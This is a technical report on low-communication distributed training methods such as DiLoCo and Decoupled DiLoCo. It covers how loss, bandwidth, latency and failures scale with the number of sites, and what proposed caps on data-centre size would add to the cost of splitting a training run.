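1. The replicas take H inner steps from the main weights. Meanwhile, the network averages the outer gradients from the last lookahead phase.
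2. The replicas apply that average to the main weights, which gives new lookahead weights.
3. They take H inner steps from the lookahead weights, while the network averages the outer gradients from step 1.
4. They update the main weights using the mean of the two averages.

All replicas apply the same updates, so they stay in sync. The table gives the losses for a model of 134 million parameters at H = 30. Data-parallel training of the same model reached a loss of 2.936.

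| Method | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 | M = 16 | Rise from M = 2 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2.941 | 2.961 | 3.029 | 3.143 | 6.9% |
| LACCO | 2.953 | 2.988 | 3.054 | 3.154 | 6.8% |
| Eager DiLoCo | 2.946 | 3.020 | 3.183 | 3.445 | 16.9% |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 3.027 | 3.117 | 3.209 | 3.353 | 10.8% |

Eager DiLoCo is almost as good as DiLoCo with two replicas but is by far the worst method with 16. Its share of fresh information shrinks as replicas are added, but that alone would only make it as bad as Delayed DiLoCo. Drift between the replicas probably accounts for the rest. LACCO's loss is at most 1% higher than DiLoCo's, and the gap does not grow with the number of replicas.

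These rises are probably steeper than they would be in practice, because the experiment had no retuning for each M and, with 16 replicas, each processed only four sequences per step. In Horoi and colleagues' retuned DiLoCo runs, with a global batch four times as large, the loss of a slightly bigger model rose by 4.3% over the same range. The overlapping methods did better on larger models. With four replicas, Eager DiLoCo's penalty fell from 2.9% at 134 million parameters to 0.7% at 500 million, although Delayed DiLoCo's was still 4.6% at the larger size.

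LACCO works best at short intervals. It matched DiLoCo at H = 10 and H = 15 but was 2.9% worse at H = 75, possibly because the two versions of the weights move further apart in longer phases.

Sending less data seems safer than applying it late. In tests with eight replicas of a 416-million-parameter model, Thérien and colleagues compressed each number in the outer gradients to four bits without raising the loss, for both DiLoCo and MuLoCo. Synchronising a third of the model every ten steps, instead of all of it every 30, did no harm either. Neither test varied the number of replicas, so they don't show whether either change would make the loss rise faster as replicas are added.

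### How much of the gain a single site could share

A developer with one large site can also use most of these improvements. At 512 million parameters, IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo by 0.041 with one replica, 0.065 with eight and 0.147 with 64. The one-replica gain, which doesn't come from splitting, is nearly two thirds of the gain with eight replicas but little more than a quarter of the gain with 64. IsoLoCo therefore reduces the harm from splitting, but mainly when there are many replicas.

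Measuring each method against its own one-replica version removes the shared improvement. On that basis, going from one replica to 64 raised the loss of the 512-million-parameter model by 8.9% with DiLoCo and 4.9% with IsoLoCo. Going from one to 128 raised the loss of the 178-million-parameter model by 16.9% with DiLoCo and 11.2% with IsoLoCo. In these cases, IsoLoCo thus removes between a third and a half of the increase in loss from adding replicas.

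The choice of inner optimiser affects the single-site baseline even more. Data-parallel SOAP is the stronger baseline, with a loss 3.1% lower than data-parallel AdamW's at 512 million parameters. The best low-communication result was worse than this baseline by 0.6% with eight replicas, 3.2% with 64 and 3.9% with 96.

Making up for these penalties still takes a lot of computation. Based on a power law fitted to the two data-parallel SOAP runs, eight replicas need about 1.15 times the computation to match a single site, 64 need about 2 times and 96 need about 2.4 times. Plain DiLoCo with 64 replicas needed about seven times the computation, even when compared with data-parallel AdamW.

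Larger models may need less extra computation than this. With 64 replicas, all four optimisers had smaller penalties at 512 million parameters than at 178 million, and SPlus's fell by more than half. But SOAP and SPlus were not tested above 512 million parameters, and Muon's advantage in small models did not carry over to the 15-billion-parameter runs, so it is risky to assume that a frontier developer would get the full benefit of SOAP or SPlus.

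## Links, delays and breakdowns as facilities are added

The penalty compares models after the same number of tokens, however long the training took. Elapsed time also depends on the links between sites, the slowest site and how often something breaks, so a method that uses more computation can still finish sooner. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long a 7-billion-parameter model would need to reach a given perplexity over links of 10 gigabits a second. Four replicas that synchronised every 500 steps needed 95.5 hours of computation, nearly twice the 50.7 hours for data-parallel training. But they finished in 95.6 hours, while data-parallel training took 147.9 because it spent 97.2 hours communicating.

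### How much data each site sends

Suppose M sites each hold one replica, and S is the size of one outer gradient. In a ring exchange, each site sends data only to the next site in the ring.

1. Every site cuts its outer gradient into M equal pieces.
2. The sites pass pieces to their neighbours M − 1 times, and each neighbour adds its own version of the piece. Every site then has the complete sum for one piece.
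3. The sites pass the completed pieces around the ring another M − 1 times, until everyone has all of them.

Each transfer has size S/M, so

data sent by each site = 2(M − 1)/M × S

Each site also receives this amount, which never exceeds 2S. With a central server, each site sends and receives S, but the server must receive M × S and send the same amount.

The table uses the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights, so S is 160 gigabits. The server and each site can send and receive at 10 gigabits a second.

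| M | Ring: sent by each site | Ring: time | Server: data received | Server: time to receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 gigabits | 16 s | 320 gigabits | 32 s |
| 8 | 280 gigabits | 28 s | 1,280 gigabits | 128 s |
| 16 | 300 gigabits | 30 s | 2,560 gigabits | 256 s |

The server then takes the same amount of time to send the new weights back. For comparison, 100 inner steps of 0.8 seconds take 80 seconds. Going from eight sites to 16 adds two seconds to the ring exchange, but the server would need a link twice as fast to keep its transfer time the same.

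The bandwidth requirements simulated in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* follow the ring formula. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, low-communication training needs 1.7 gigabits a second with two data centres and 3.0 with eight to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. Data-parallel training needs 104 gigabits a second with two and 183 with eight. By the formula, going from eight data centres to 16 would raise these requirements by only 7%.

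Sani and colleagues point out that a ring runs at the speed of its slowest link, which in their network was the one between Quebec and Maharashtra. They also note that a ring fails if a site drops out, whereas a server can average whatever arrives. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the central server but divides it into M parts, one for each replica, so no single machine handles all the traffic.

Over the ordinary internet, even occasional exchanges take noticeable time. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven, according to the research group Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Synchronisation took 16% of the total time, though training during the exchange could hide much of that delay.

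### When delay matters more than volume

A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so even a tiny message needs 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres of cable. A ring exchange among M sites involves 2(M − 1) transfers, one after another. If neighbouring sites are 50 milliseconds apart, the delays add up to 0.1 seconds with two sites, 0.7 with eight and 1.5 with 16. The data volume per site levels off as M rises, but the total delay keeps growing if each new site is as far from its neighbours as the others are.

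With 16 sites and links of 10 gigabits a second, a delay of 1.5 seconds is small compared with the 30 seconds spent sending data. The two would be equal at 200 gigabits a second, and beyond that, faster links would help less and less. Low-communication training with H = 100 has this delay once every 80 seconds of computation. Data-parallel training would have it in every 0.8-second step, so it would be slow at these distances at any bandwidth.

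Delay can also make up most of the exchange time when sites exchange small pieces often. Decoupled DiLoCo splits the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step. In the 10-billion-weight example, one fragment at 4 bits per weight is about 1.7 gigabits. A ring exchange among the 16 sites would take 0.3 seconds of sending and 1.5 seconds of delay. The replicas can keep training during the exchange, but the result reaches them more than two steps late.

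### Waiting for the slowest site

In a synchronous method, no site can finish the exchange until every site has delivered its outer gradient, so each round lasts as long as the slowest site takes. If a round normally takes 80 seconds and each of M sites independently has a 5% chance of being 20 seconds late, the chance that at least one site is late is 1 − 0.95^M.

| M | Chance that the round is late | Expected delay per round |
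|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 10% | 2.0 s |
| 8 | 34% | 6.7 s |
| 16 | 56% | 11.2 s |

The expected delay grows as sites are added, even though each site is as reliable as before. It can't exceed 20 seconds in this example, because several late sites hold up the round no longer than one does. The delay would grow more slowly if the same event, such as a regional network fault, tended to affect several sites at once.

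Synchronising less often reduces the waiting caused by random variation in step times. Suppose step times are normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.08. The slowest of 16 sites is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so data-parallel training, which synchronises at every step, loses 0.14 seconds per step, or 18%. If the sites synchronise every 100 steps instead, and step times are independent, fast and slow steps partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is only 0.8 seconds, and the expected wait is 1.4 seconds in 80, less than 2%.

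Longer rounds don't help if one site is always slower than the rest. *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DiLoCo on a model of 70 million parameters, using 16 workers of different speeds in four regions. The workers spent 47.5% of their time waiting for the slowest one. If the speeds are stable, a developer can avoid much of this waiting by giving slower sites a smaller share of each batch, but unpredictable slowdowns need a different remedy.

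### How Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the wait

Decoupled DiLoCo lets every replica keep training whether or not the others are ready.

1. Each replica reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. When a fragment of the model is due, the central synchroniser waits for a minimum number of replicas to report. This number is the quorum.
3. It waits a little longer for others to report, which is the grace window.
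4. It combines the fragments from the replicas that reported, takes an outer step and sends out the result. Any replica that missed the deadline contributes nothing this time.
5. Each replica overwrites its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, without stopping in between.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be spare. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, an update may arrive two steps after it was due, so

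spare time = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to synchronise

If each step takes one second, reaching the quorum takes 0.3 seconds and synchronising takes 0.7, one second is left. The synchroniser can spend most of that second waiting for more replicas without delaying any replica.

Replicas that have done more work count for more in the average. The weight of each one is

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

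Suppose replica A has processed 2.4 million tokens in 24 steps. B is half as fast and has processed 1.2 million in 12 steps, while C has lost half its chips and has processed 1.2 million in 24 steps. The weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1. C gets less weight than B, although both processed the same number of tokens, because C's batches were smaller and noisier.

The team tested this system with eight replicas on two types of Google chip. The slowest replicas were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When the system waited for all eight replicas, goodput, the share of allocated chip time spent on useful training steps, was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the synchroniser often received only one replica's work at a time, and the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace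 window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%, so a short wait gave most of the benefit of synchronising together.

The team also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the replicas in one data centre. Data-parallel training across the same sites was more than ten times slower. The team acknowledges that this comparison favours Decoupled DiLoCo, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for data-parallel training.

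### Breakdowns in very large systems

The more chips a run uses, the more often one of them fails. If chips fail independently,

average time between failures = average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. An ordinary data-parallel run has to stop each time. An elastic run drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but the whole system still pauses while it reorganises. If the chips are divided among eight independent replicas, only the replica with the failed chip has to pause.

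*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the goodput for simulated systems of different sizes. The first two rows are data-parallel runs.

| Replicas | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

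As a rule of thumb, M replicas have about the same goodput as a single elastic run with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total have a goodput of 88%, the same as one run with 150,000 chips.

Splitting a very large system can therefore save time. At 1.2 million chips, going from one elastic run to eight replicas cuts the time to train on a fixed number of tokens by about a third, and going from eight to 16 saves only another 5%.

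On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted, a 1% penalty corresponds to about 23% more computation, so these savings can be compared with the harm to the model. At 1.2 million chips, eight replicas do 1.52 times as much useful work per hour as one elastic run, which would make up for a penalty of about 2%. The measured penalty for eight replicas had already fallen to 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. At 150,000 chips, however, the gain makes up for a penalty of only 0.5%. Going from eight replicas to 16 at 1.2 million chips would make up for a further penalty of about 0.3%, which is less than the harm that the extra replicas did in any of the tuned experiments with small models.

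All these goodput figures come from simulated failures. The team used on the order of a thousand real chips and deliberately chose an aggressive failure rate of once per chip per year. The simulation assumes that reorganising takes tens of seconds. It includes chip failures but not failures of long-distance links or whole sites, which would become more common as a developer added facilities. More reliable chips or faster recovery would also shrink the advantage of splitting.

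A developer can also get this benefit at one large site by running eight independent replicas in the same building, with faster links between them than separate facilities would have.

Separate sites make it easier to use chips that are available only some of the time. Another test of Decoupled DiLoCo started with four replicas and raised the number to 16 for half of the total computation. Training took 62% as long as with four replicas throughout. An elastic data-parallel run with the same extra chips took 80% as long as its own baseline, partly because it had to stop and copy the model to the new chips. A replica that joins Decoupled DiLoCo also needs a copy of the model, but the others can keep training for up to 24 steps while the copy arrives.

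### Grouping sites into fewer replicas

The number of replicas can differ from the number of sites. Sites with fast enough links can average their gradients at every step and act as one replica, so 16 sites might form two replicas of eight each.

The two groups exchange outer gradients over the slower long-distance links every H steps, so in terms of loss this is DiLoCo with M = 2. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, the penalty for a 512-million-parameter model was 2.8% with 16 replicas but only 0.2% with two. Grouping also reduces long-distance traffic, because all eight sites in a group have the same weights and each needs to send only an eighth of the outer gradient to the other group.

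Grouping sites requires much more bandwidth within each group. In the simulations with eight data centres and a 5-billion-parameter model, data-parallel training needed about 60 times as much bandwidth as Decoupled DiLoCo to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The sites in a group must also be close enough that delay doesn't slow every step, and they all have to wait for the slowest site.

If the links aren't fast enough for this, nearby sites can still synchronise more often than distant ones. *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) describes hierarchical local SGD, in which workers average their weights more often within a group than across groups. The 16 facilities might, for instance, average within each group every ten steps and across both groups every 100.

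This probably removes less of the penalty than true grouping does. Frequent weight averaging limits drift and reduces long-distance traffic, but each site still applies AdamW to its own small batch, which seemed to cause most of the harm in the experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues.

Newer versions also let the groups work at their own pace. In *PowerScale* (2026), nearby sites form clusters and wait for one another, since they finish at similar times. Each cluster sends its result to a global server when ready, and the server weights it by the cluster's size. If 16 sites form two clusters, they make two long-distance transmissions every few rounds instead of 16 every round.

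HALoS also removes the waiting within regions. Each worker sends its changes to a regional server, which applies them immediately. After a set number of changes, the regional server sends their sum to a global server and carries on training. When the global model comes back, the regional server blends it with its own. Kim and colleagues report that HALoS reached the same loss as DiLoCo up to 7.5 times as fast. That figure comes from workers of unequal speed, the case where a synchronous method does worst, so equally fast sites would gain less.

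### Joining large sites by dedicated fibre

With enough fibre, two dozen distant sites could act as one replica. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites, carrying 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second in each direction. The sites would average their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, so there would be no penalty from splitting the run among them.

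The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens. One gradient at 16 bits per parameter is about 1.15 petabits. The ring sends data both ways at once, so each link carries about one gradient's worth in each direction, which takes 190 milliseconds. Signals take another 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Processing a batch takes about five seconds, so the exchange would lengthen training by at most 5%, or five days in a 100-day run. Overlapping the exchange with computation would reduce the added time.

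Sending the data takes up most of the exchange time here, despite the very high bandwidth. The delay depends mainly on the total cable length, and each additional site on the route adds only about 28 microseconds of switching time. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Such links would be harder to support at smaller sites, because adding sites hardly reduces the traffic at each one. With 230 sites instead of 23, each would have about 43 megawatts and 220 racks of servers. On the study's figures, those racks' network ports could carry about 6.4 petabits per second in total, but two links of 6 petabits per second would need 12. Epoch AI notes that separate devices could do the averaging and halve the load on the servers, which would just about be enough. A smaller model would also need less bandwidth.

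On a much smaller scale, Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The estimate of a 5% slowdown covers only communication. The proposed system has about 3.7 million chips, and all of them must finish every step together. At one failure per chip per year, something would break every 8.5 seconds. In Google's simulation, a single elastic run fell to 40% goodput with only 2.4 million chips. A single 10-gigawatt campus would have the same problem, because it comes from the number of chips, not the number of sites. In either case, the developer could divide the system into a few replicas. Grouping the 23 sites into four, for example, would mean that each breakdown interrupted only about a quarter of the chips. In the simulation, goodput was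 73% with four replicas and the same number of chips.

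## What a cap on facility size does to the cost of pooling

The further a cap on facility size falls below the computing power a developer needs, the more extra computation pooling takes, because the developer must use more sites and more sites usually mean more replicas. In models of 178 million to 2.4 billion parameters, dividing a run between two replicas took at most 5% more computation, and dividing it among eight took 25% to 64% more. With 128 replicas, it took about 24 times as much, though that figure comes from one very small model. Most proposals called compute caps would not have this effect, because they limit the computation used for a model or require owners to register large clusters, without limiting facility size.

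### Which proposals limit the size of a facility

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty with a threshold that looks like a very low cap on facility size. Any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

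The draft treaty sets no upper limit on the size of a declared facility, and its rules favour larger ones. States may not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the treaty's technical body can order them to consolidate. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if their owners network them to work together, so sites that pool their chips must be declared just as a single large site must.

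The treaty does cap training: it bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval above 10²². These limits apply wherever the chips are, and they are slightly stricter for split runs, which need more computation for the same result. If splitting a run multiplies the computation it needs by 1.5, a split run of 10²⁴ operations is only as good as a single-site run of about 6.7 × 10²³.

Two other proposals cap computation. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls for a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations on everything that goes into a model's output, and another of 10²⁰ operations a second on how fast a model runs. Developers would have to report once they reach 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁸ a second. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti. Its main provision bans the development of AI systems that use more than a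 set amount of computation.

Limits on the links between chips come closer to a size cap. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises a report that suggests physical limits on chip-to-chip networking. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which could cap the number of chips that can communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside link that can carry text but not training gradients. This would not cap the size of a facility, because one building could hold any number of such groups. For training, though, each group would resemble a small site with a very slow connection.

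The closest thing to a real size cap is a set of American proposals to restrict data centre construction, described here from their critics' accounts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that politicians of both parties, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, want some federal limit on building data centres, and it objects to a moratorium based on "arbitrary ceilings". Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* describes Sanders's moratorium as an attempt to constrain computing power by regulating buildings. If such a ban covered only new sites above a certain size, it would cap the size of newcomers' sites, while the owners of today's largest sites could still train in one place.

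None of these is a general cap on how much computing power a facility may hold. To see how such a cap would affect the cost of pooling, suppose that one exists and that developers may openly connect as many permitted sites as they like.

### Converting loss into computation

The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, on which a 1% penalty corresponds to about 23% more computation, can convert any other penalty too. Computation grows with the square of model size, so loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.0477, half the curve's exponent of −0.0953 for model size. If a split run's loss is r times the data-parallel loss, then

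compute multiplier ≈ r^(1/0.0477) ≈ r²¹

If the loss is 5% too high, reaching the target loss takes 2.8 times as much computation, and if it is 10% too high, 7.4 times as much. The table applies this conversion to plain DiLoCo with AdamW, compared with data-parallel AdamW. The first two columns of results come from Horoi and colleagues and the last two from Charles and colleagues.

| M | 178 million parameters | 512 million | 550 million | 2.4 billion |
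|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | not run | not run |
| 64 | 8.8 | 5.8 | not run | not run |
| 128 | 24 | not run | not run | not run |

The conversion assumes that a split run improves with extra computation as fast as a data-parallel run does. Since larger models usually have smaller penalties, a developer who spends the extra computation on a larger model may need somewhat less of it than the table implies.

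The large multipliers are also sensitive to the exponent. The two data-parallel runs by Horoi and colleagues imply a slightly flatter curve than Google's, which makes the multiplier r to the power 23.5. The multiplier for eight replicas hardly changes, but it rises from 5.8 to about 7 for 64 replicas of the larger model, and from 24 to 36 for 128 replicas of the smaller model. Using 128 replicas clearly wasted most of the computation in that experiment, but the exact amount is uncertain.

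### Does each doubling cost the same?

Epoch AI has published the simplest estimate for very large numbers of sites. Using Google's results, it calculates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing training computation by 1.5. It extrapolates "naively" that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as centralised training.

The second figure follows from the first if every doubling of the number of sites multiplies the computation by the same factor. Going from one site to eight takes three doublings, so each multiplies the computation by the cube root of 1.5, or 1.145. Going from one to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, and 1.145 to the power 13.3 is 6.0. For M sites, the multiplier is M to the power 0.195.

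The starting figure of 1.5 is reasonable. Measured against DiLoCo with one replica, the Google losses for eight replicas convert to a compute multiplier of 2.3 at 35 million parameters, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.4 at 2.4 billion. The assumption that each doubling multiplies the computation needed by the same factor is less well supported, because no run in the Google study had more than eight replicas. Horoi and colleagues used more, and the next table shows how much each doubling multiplied the computation needed in their runs.

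| Doubling | Epoch AI's assumption | 178 million parameters | 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.14 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 64 to 128 | 1.14 | 2.79 | not run |

For the larger model, the assumption is about right up to eight replicas and much too low beyond that. With 64 replicas, training that model took six times as much computation as with one, the same increase Epoch AI projected for 10,000 replicas.

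Better algorithms make the projection look more plausible. With the best inner optimisers that Belilovsky and colleagues tested, 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model needed about 2.4 times the computation of the best single-site run. M to the power 0.195, where M is the number of replicas, also gives 2.4 at M = 96. But the cost was still accelerating, and between 64 and 96 replicas it grew roughly as M to the power 0.4.

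Batch size is another reason to distrust the figure for 10,000 replicas. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on batches of 63 million tokens. Split among 10,000 replicas, such a batch gives each one 6,300 tokens, or about three of the 2,048-token sequences used in the small experiments. The 128-replica run gave each replica two such sequences and performed badly. The sixfold estimate for 10,000 replicas is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless developers use far larger batches or find better methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also estimates that efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

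### Dividing the largest data centre

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating site, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Suppose a developer needs that much computing power for a 100-day run, but a size cap forces it to split the run across smaller sites of equal size, each holding one replica.

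Suppose the compute multiplier is M^g, where M is the number of sites. With g = 0.2, close to Epoch AI's value, eight sites need 8^0.2 = 1.52 times the computation. The developer can keep the total at 946 megawatts and train for 152 days, or add sites to finish in 100 days. Adding sites takes more than 1.52 times as many, because each new site is another replica and raises the multiplier again.

To find the number of sites, let P be the computing power the run would need at a single site and c the cap. M full sites supply Mc in total, and the run needs P × M^g. Setting these equal gives

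M = (P/c)^(1/(1−g))

Halving the cap c therefore multiplies the number of sites by 2^(1/(1−g)). If splitting did no harm, g would be 0 and the number of sites would double. With g = 0.2, it rises by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.38. Each site is half as large, so total computing power rises by 19%.

| Cap per site | Sites that hold 946 MW | Length of a 100-day run on those sites | Sites needed to finish in 100 days | Total power of those sites |
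|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 MW | 2 | 115 days | 2.4 | 1.1 GW |
| 118 MW | 8 | 152 days | 13.5 | 1.6 GW |
| 59 MW | 16 | 174 days | 32 | 1.9 GW |
| 7.4 MW | 128 | 264 days | 431 | 3.2 GW |

(A fraction means that the last site need not be full.)

If g is 0.2, a rule that allows two large sites adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for a 100-day run, and a rule that forces the same work into 7-megawatt sites more than triples it. A rich developer could still pay for the difference. These figures cover only computing power. Each extra site also needs its own building, staff, grid connection and long-distance link.

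The measured multipliers give a wider range. For 16 sites, the run would take about 240 days with the penalty measured for the 178-million-parameter model, and about 123 days with the 1.0% penalty that Thérien and colleagues measured for a 15-billion-parameter model with AdamW. For two sites, every measurement in the conversion table implies 105 days or fewer, so g = 0.2 overstates how much a high cap slows the run. For 128 sites, the only measurement implies more than six years. That figure is unreliable as a forecast for a frontier model, but nobody has published a better one.

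The formula breaks down when g reaches 1. At that point, doubling the sites doubles the computation needed, so the extra sites don't help. Above 1, they make things worse. Any figure above 2 in the table of doublings means g is above 1, so both small models had passed the limit by 64 replicas.

Dividing the number of replicas by the compute multiplier shows the same limit. For the 512-million-parameter model, 32 or 64 equal sites do as much useful work as about 11 would if splitting the training caused no loss of efficiency. For the 178-million-parameter model, the equivalent number peaks at about 8 with 32 sites and falls to about 5 with 128. If a cap were low enough to require that many sites, then with this algorithm and model size, no number of them could match one large facility.

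A real developer would probably reach the limit later. Horoi and colleagues kept total computation fixed, so adding replicas left each one with less to do. A developer who adds whole sites also adds computation, and could use it to train a larger model with a bigger batch. The better optimisers also help, since with them g was only about 0.4 even near 96 replicas. But g rises with M in every series long enough to show it, so assuming a constant g understates the penalty from each further halving of the cap.

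### Sites too small to hold a replica

So far, each site has had enough memory to hold a full replica. The memory floor is the smallest size at which a site can do this, and smaller sites have to share one replica with other sites.

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. With AdamW in the usual mix of precisions, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of AdamW's two running averages, 16 bytes in all. For a model with the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, that comes to

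671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one replica fills about 134 of them. In practice it needs more, because the chips also need room for intermediate results. Those 134 chips alone have more than eight times the 1,280 gigabytes above which Scher and colleagues would require a cluster to be declared.

A site needs little power to meet this floor. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 134 of them need less than 0.2 megawatts. Even the 7.4-megawatt sites in the example could each hold many copies of such a model. For models of this size, a cap in megawatts would raise costs by increasing the number of replicas long before it made sites too small to hold the model in memory.

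But the floor rises in proportion to model size. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run trains a model of 72 trillion parameters, and each replica would need about 1,150 terabytes of memory. That would take 14,400 H100s drawing roughly 19 megawatts, though newer chips with more memory per kilowatt would lower the power figure. A 7.4-megawatt site could not hold a replica, so three sites would have to share each one, and 128 sites would hold only 42 replicas.

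Below the memory floor, a lower cap no longer adds replicas, so the loss penalty stops growing. But communication gets much harder, because sites that each hold part of a model have to pass intermediate results to one another within every training step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists as an open question whether reductions in communication like DiLoCo's are possible when a model is split this way. Until someone achieves them, a cap that low would probably either slow training severely or restrict developers to smaller models.

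### How far larger models lower the cost

The main reason to doubt these multipliers is that they come from small models. With eight replicas, the Google losses convert to 2.2 times the computation of data-parallel training at 35 million parameters but only 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. If the loss penalty keeps halving with every tenfold increase in model size, it will be about 0.35% at 100 billion parameters, and a cap that split training across eight sites would add only 8% to the computation.

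Part of that improvement may be an artifact of converting loss into computation. As models grow, their loss falls more slowly, so recovering a given percentage of it takes more computation. Charles and colleagues measured a data-parallel loss of 2.224 at 4 billion parameters and 2.090 at 10 billion. At that rate the multiplier is about r²⁹ instead of r²¹, so making up a 1% loss penalty takes 34% more computation.

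For four replicas, the penalty was about 0.3% at both 2.4 and 10 billion parameters, but the extra computation it represents rises from about 6% to about 9%. This increase may not be real, because the researchers did not tune the two largest models directly. Still, a shrinking penalty is not enough to show that splitting adds proportionally less computation as models grow. For eight replicas at 100 billion parameters, the steeper conversion gives 11% extra computation instead of 8%, which is still small.

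There is much less evidence for 64 or more sites. The rough guess of a 3% penalty for 64 replicas at 100 billion parameters converts to between 1.9 and 2.4 times the computation, close to the 2.3 times predicted with g = 0.2. The evidence from larger models therefore weakens the case that a cap producing eight sites greatly increases the computation needed, but it does not yet show that the increase would be small with a hundred sites.

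### Grouped sites and breakdowns

Well-connected sites can act as a single replica, so a cap on facility size does not by itself set the number of replicas. If 16 sites form two groups of eight, the multiplier for the 512-million-parameter model falls from 1.8 to 1.05, so a developer who can afford the links could avoid nearly all the loss penalty.

Grouping sites over fibre helps much more under a high cap than under a low one. Fibre costs little compared with sites of several hundred megawatts, as in Epoch AI's plan, but a 7-megawatt site would need nearly the same connection for a small fraction of the chips. Grouping therefore widens the gap between a rule that allows a few large facilities and one that forces computing into many small ones.

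A cap adds a smaller penalty in very large runs, because a developer with a million chips might want several replicas even at one site to limit the effect of breakdowns. If it would have used eight replicas at one site, a cap that leads to eight sites adds links and buildings but no further loss penalty. Going from eight replicas to 16 would take 15% more computation with g = 0.2. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, the same change also raised goodput by about 6%, which leaves a net penalty of around 9%.

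### What developers would build without a cap

The efficiency lost to a cap also depends on how large developers would otherwise make their sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says the efficiency lost by splitting is hard to quantify but must be substantial, since companies push for giant data centres even though power for them is hard to find. This is only weak evidence about training, because companies may also prefer one giant site for needing only one team, one set of permits and one internal network.

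Electricity shortages already push developers to split training across sites. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and they expect power constraints to make this more common. A cap above the size that the local grid can supply would add nothing to these developers' costs. Kryś and colleagues also stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing the amount needed.

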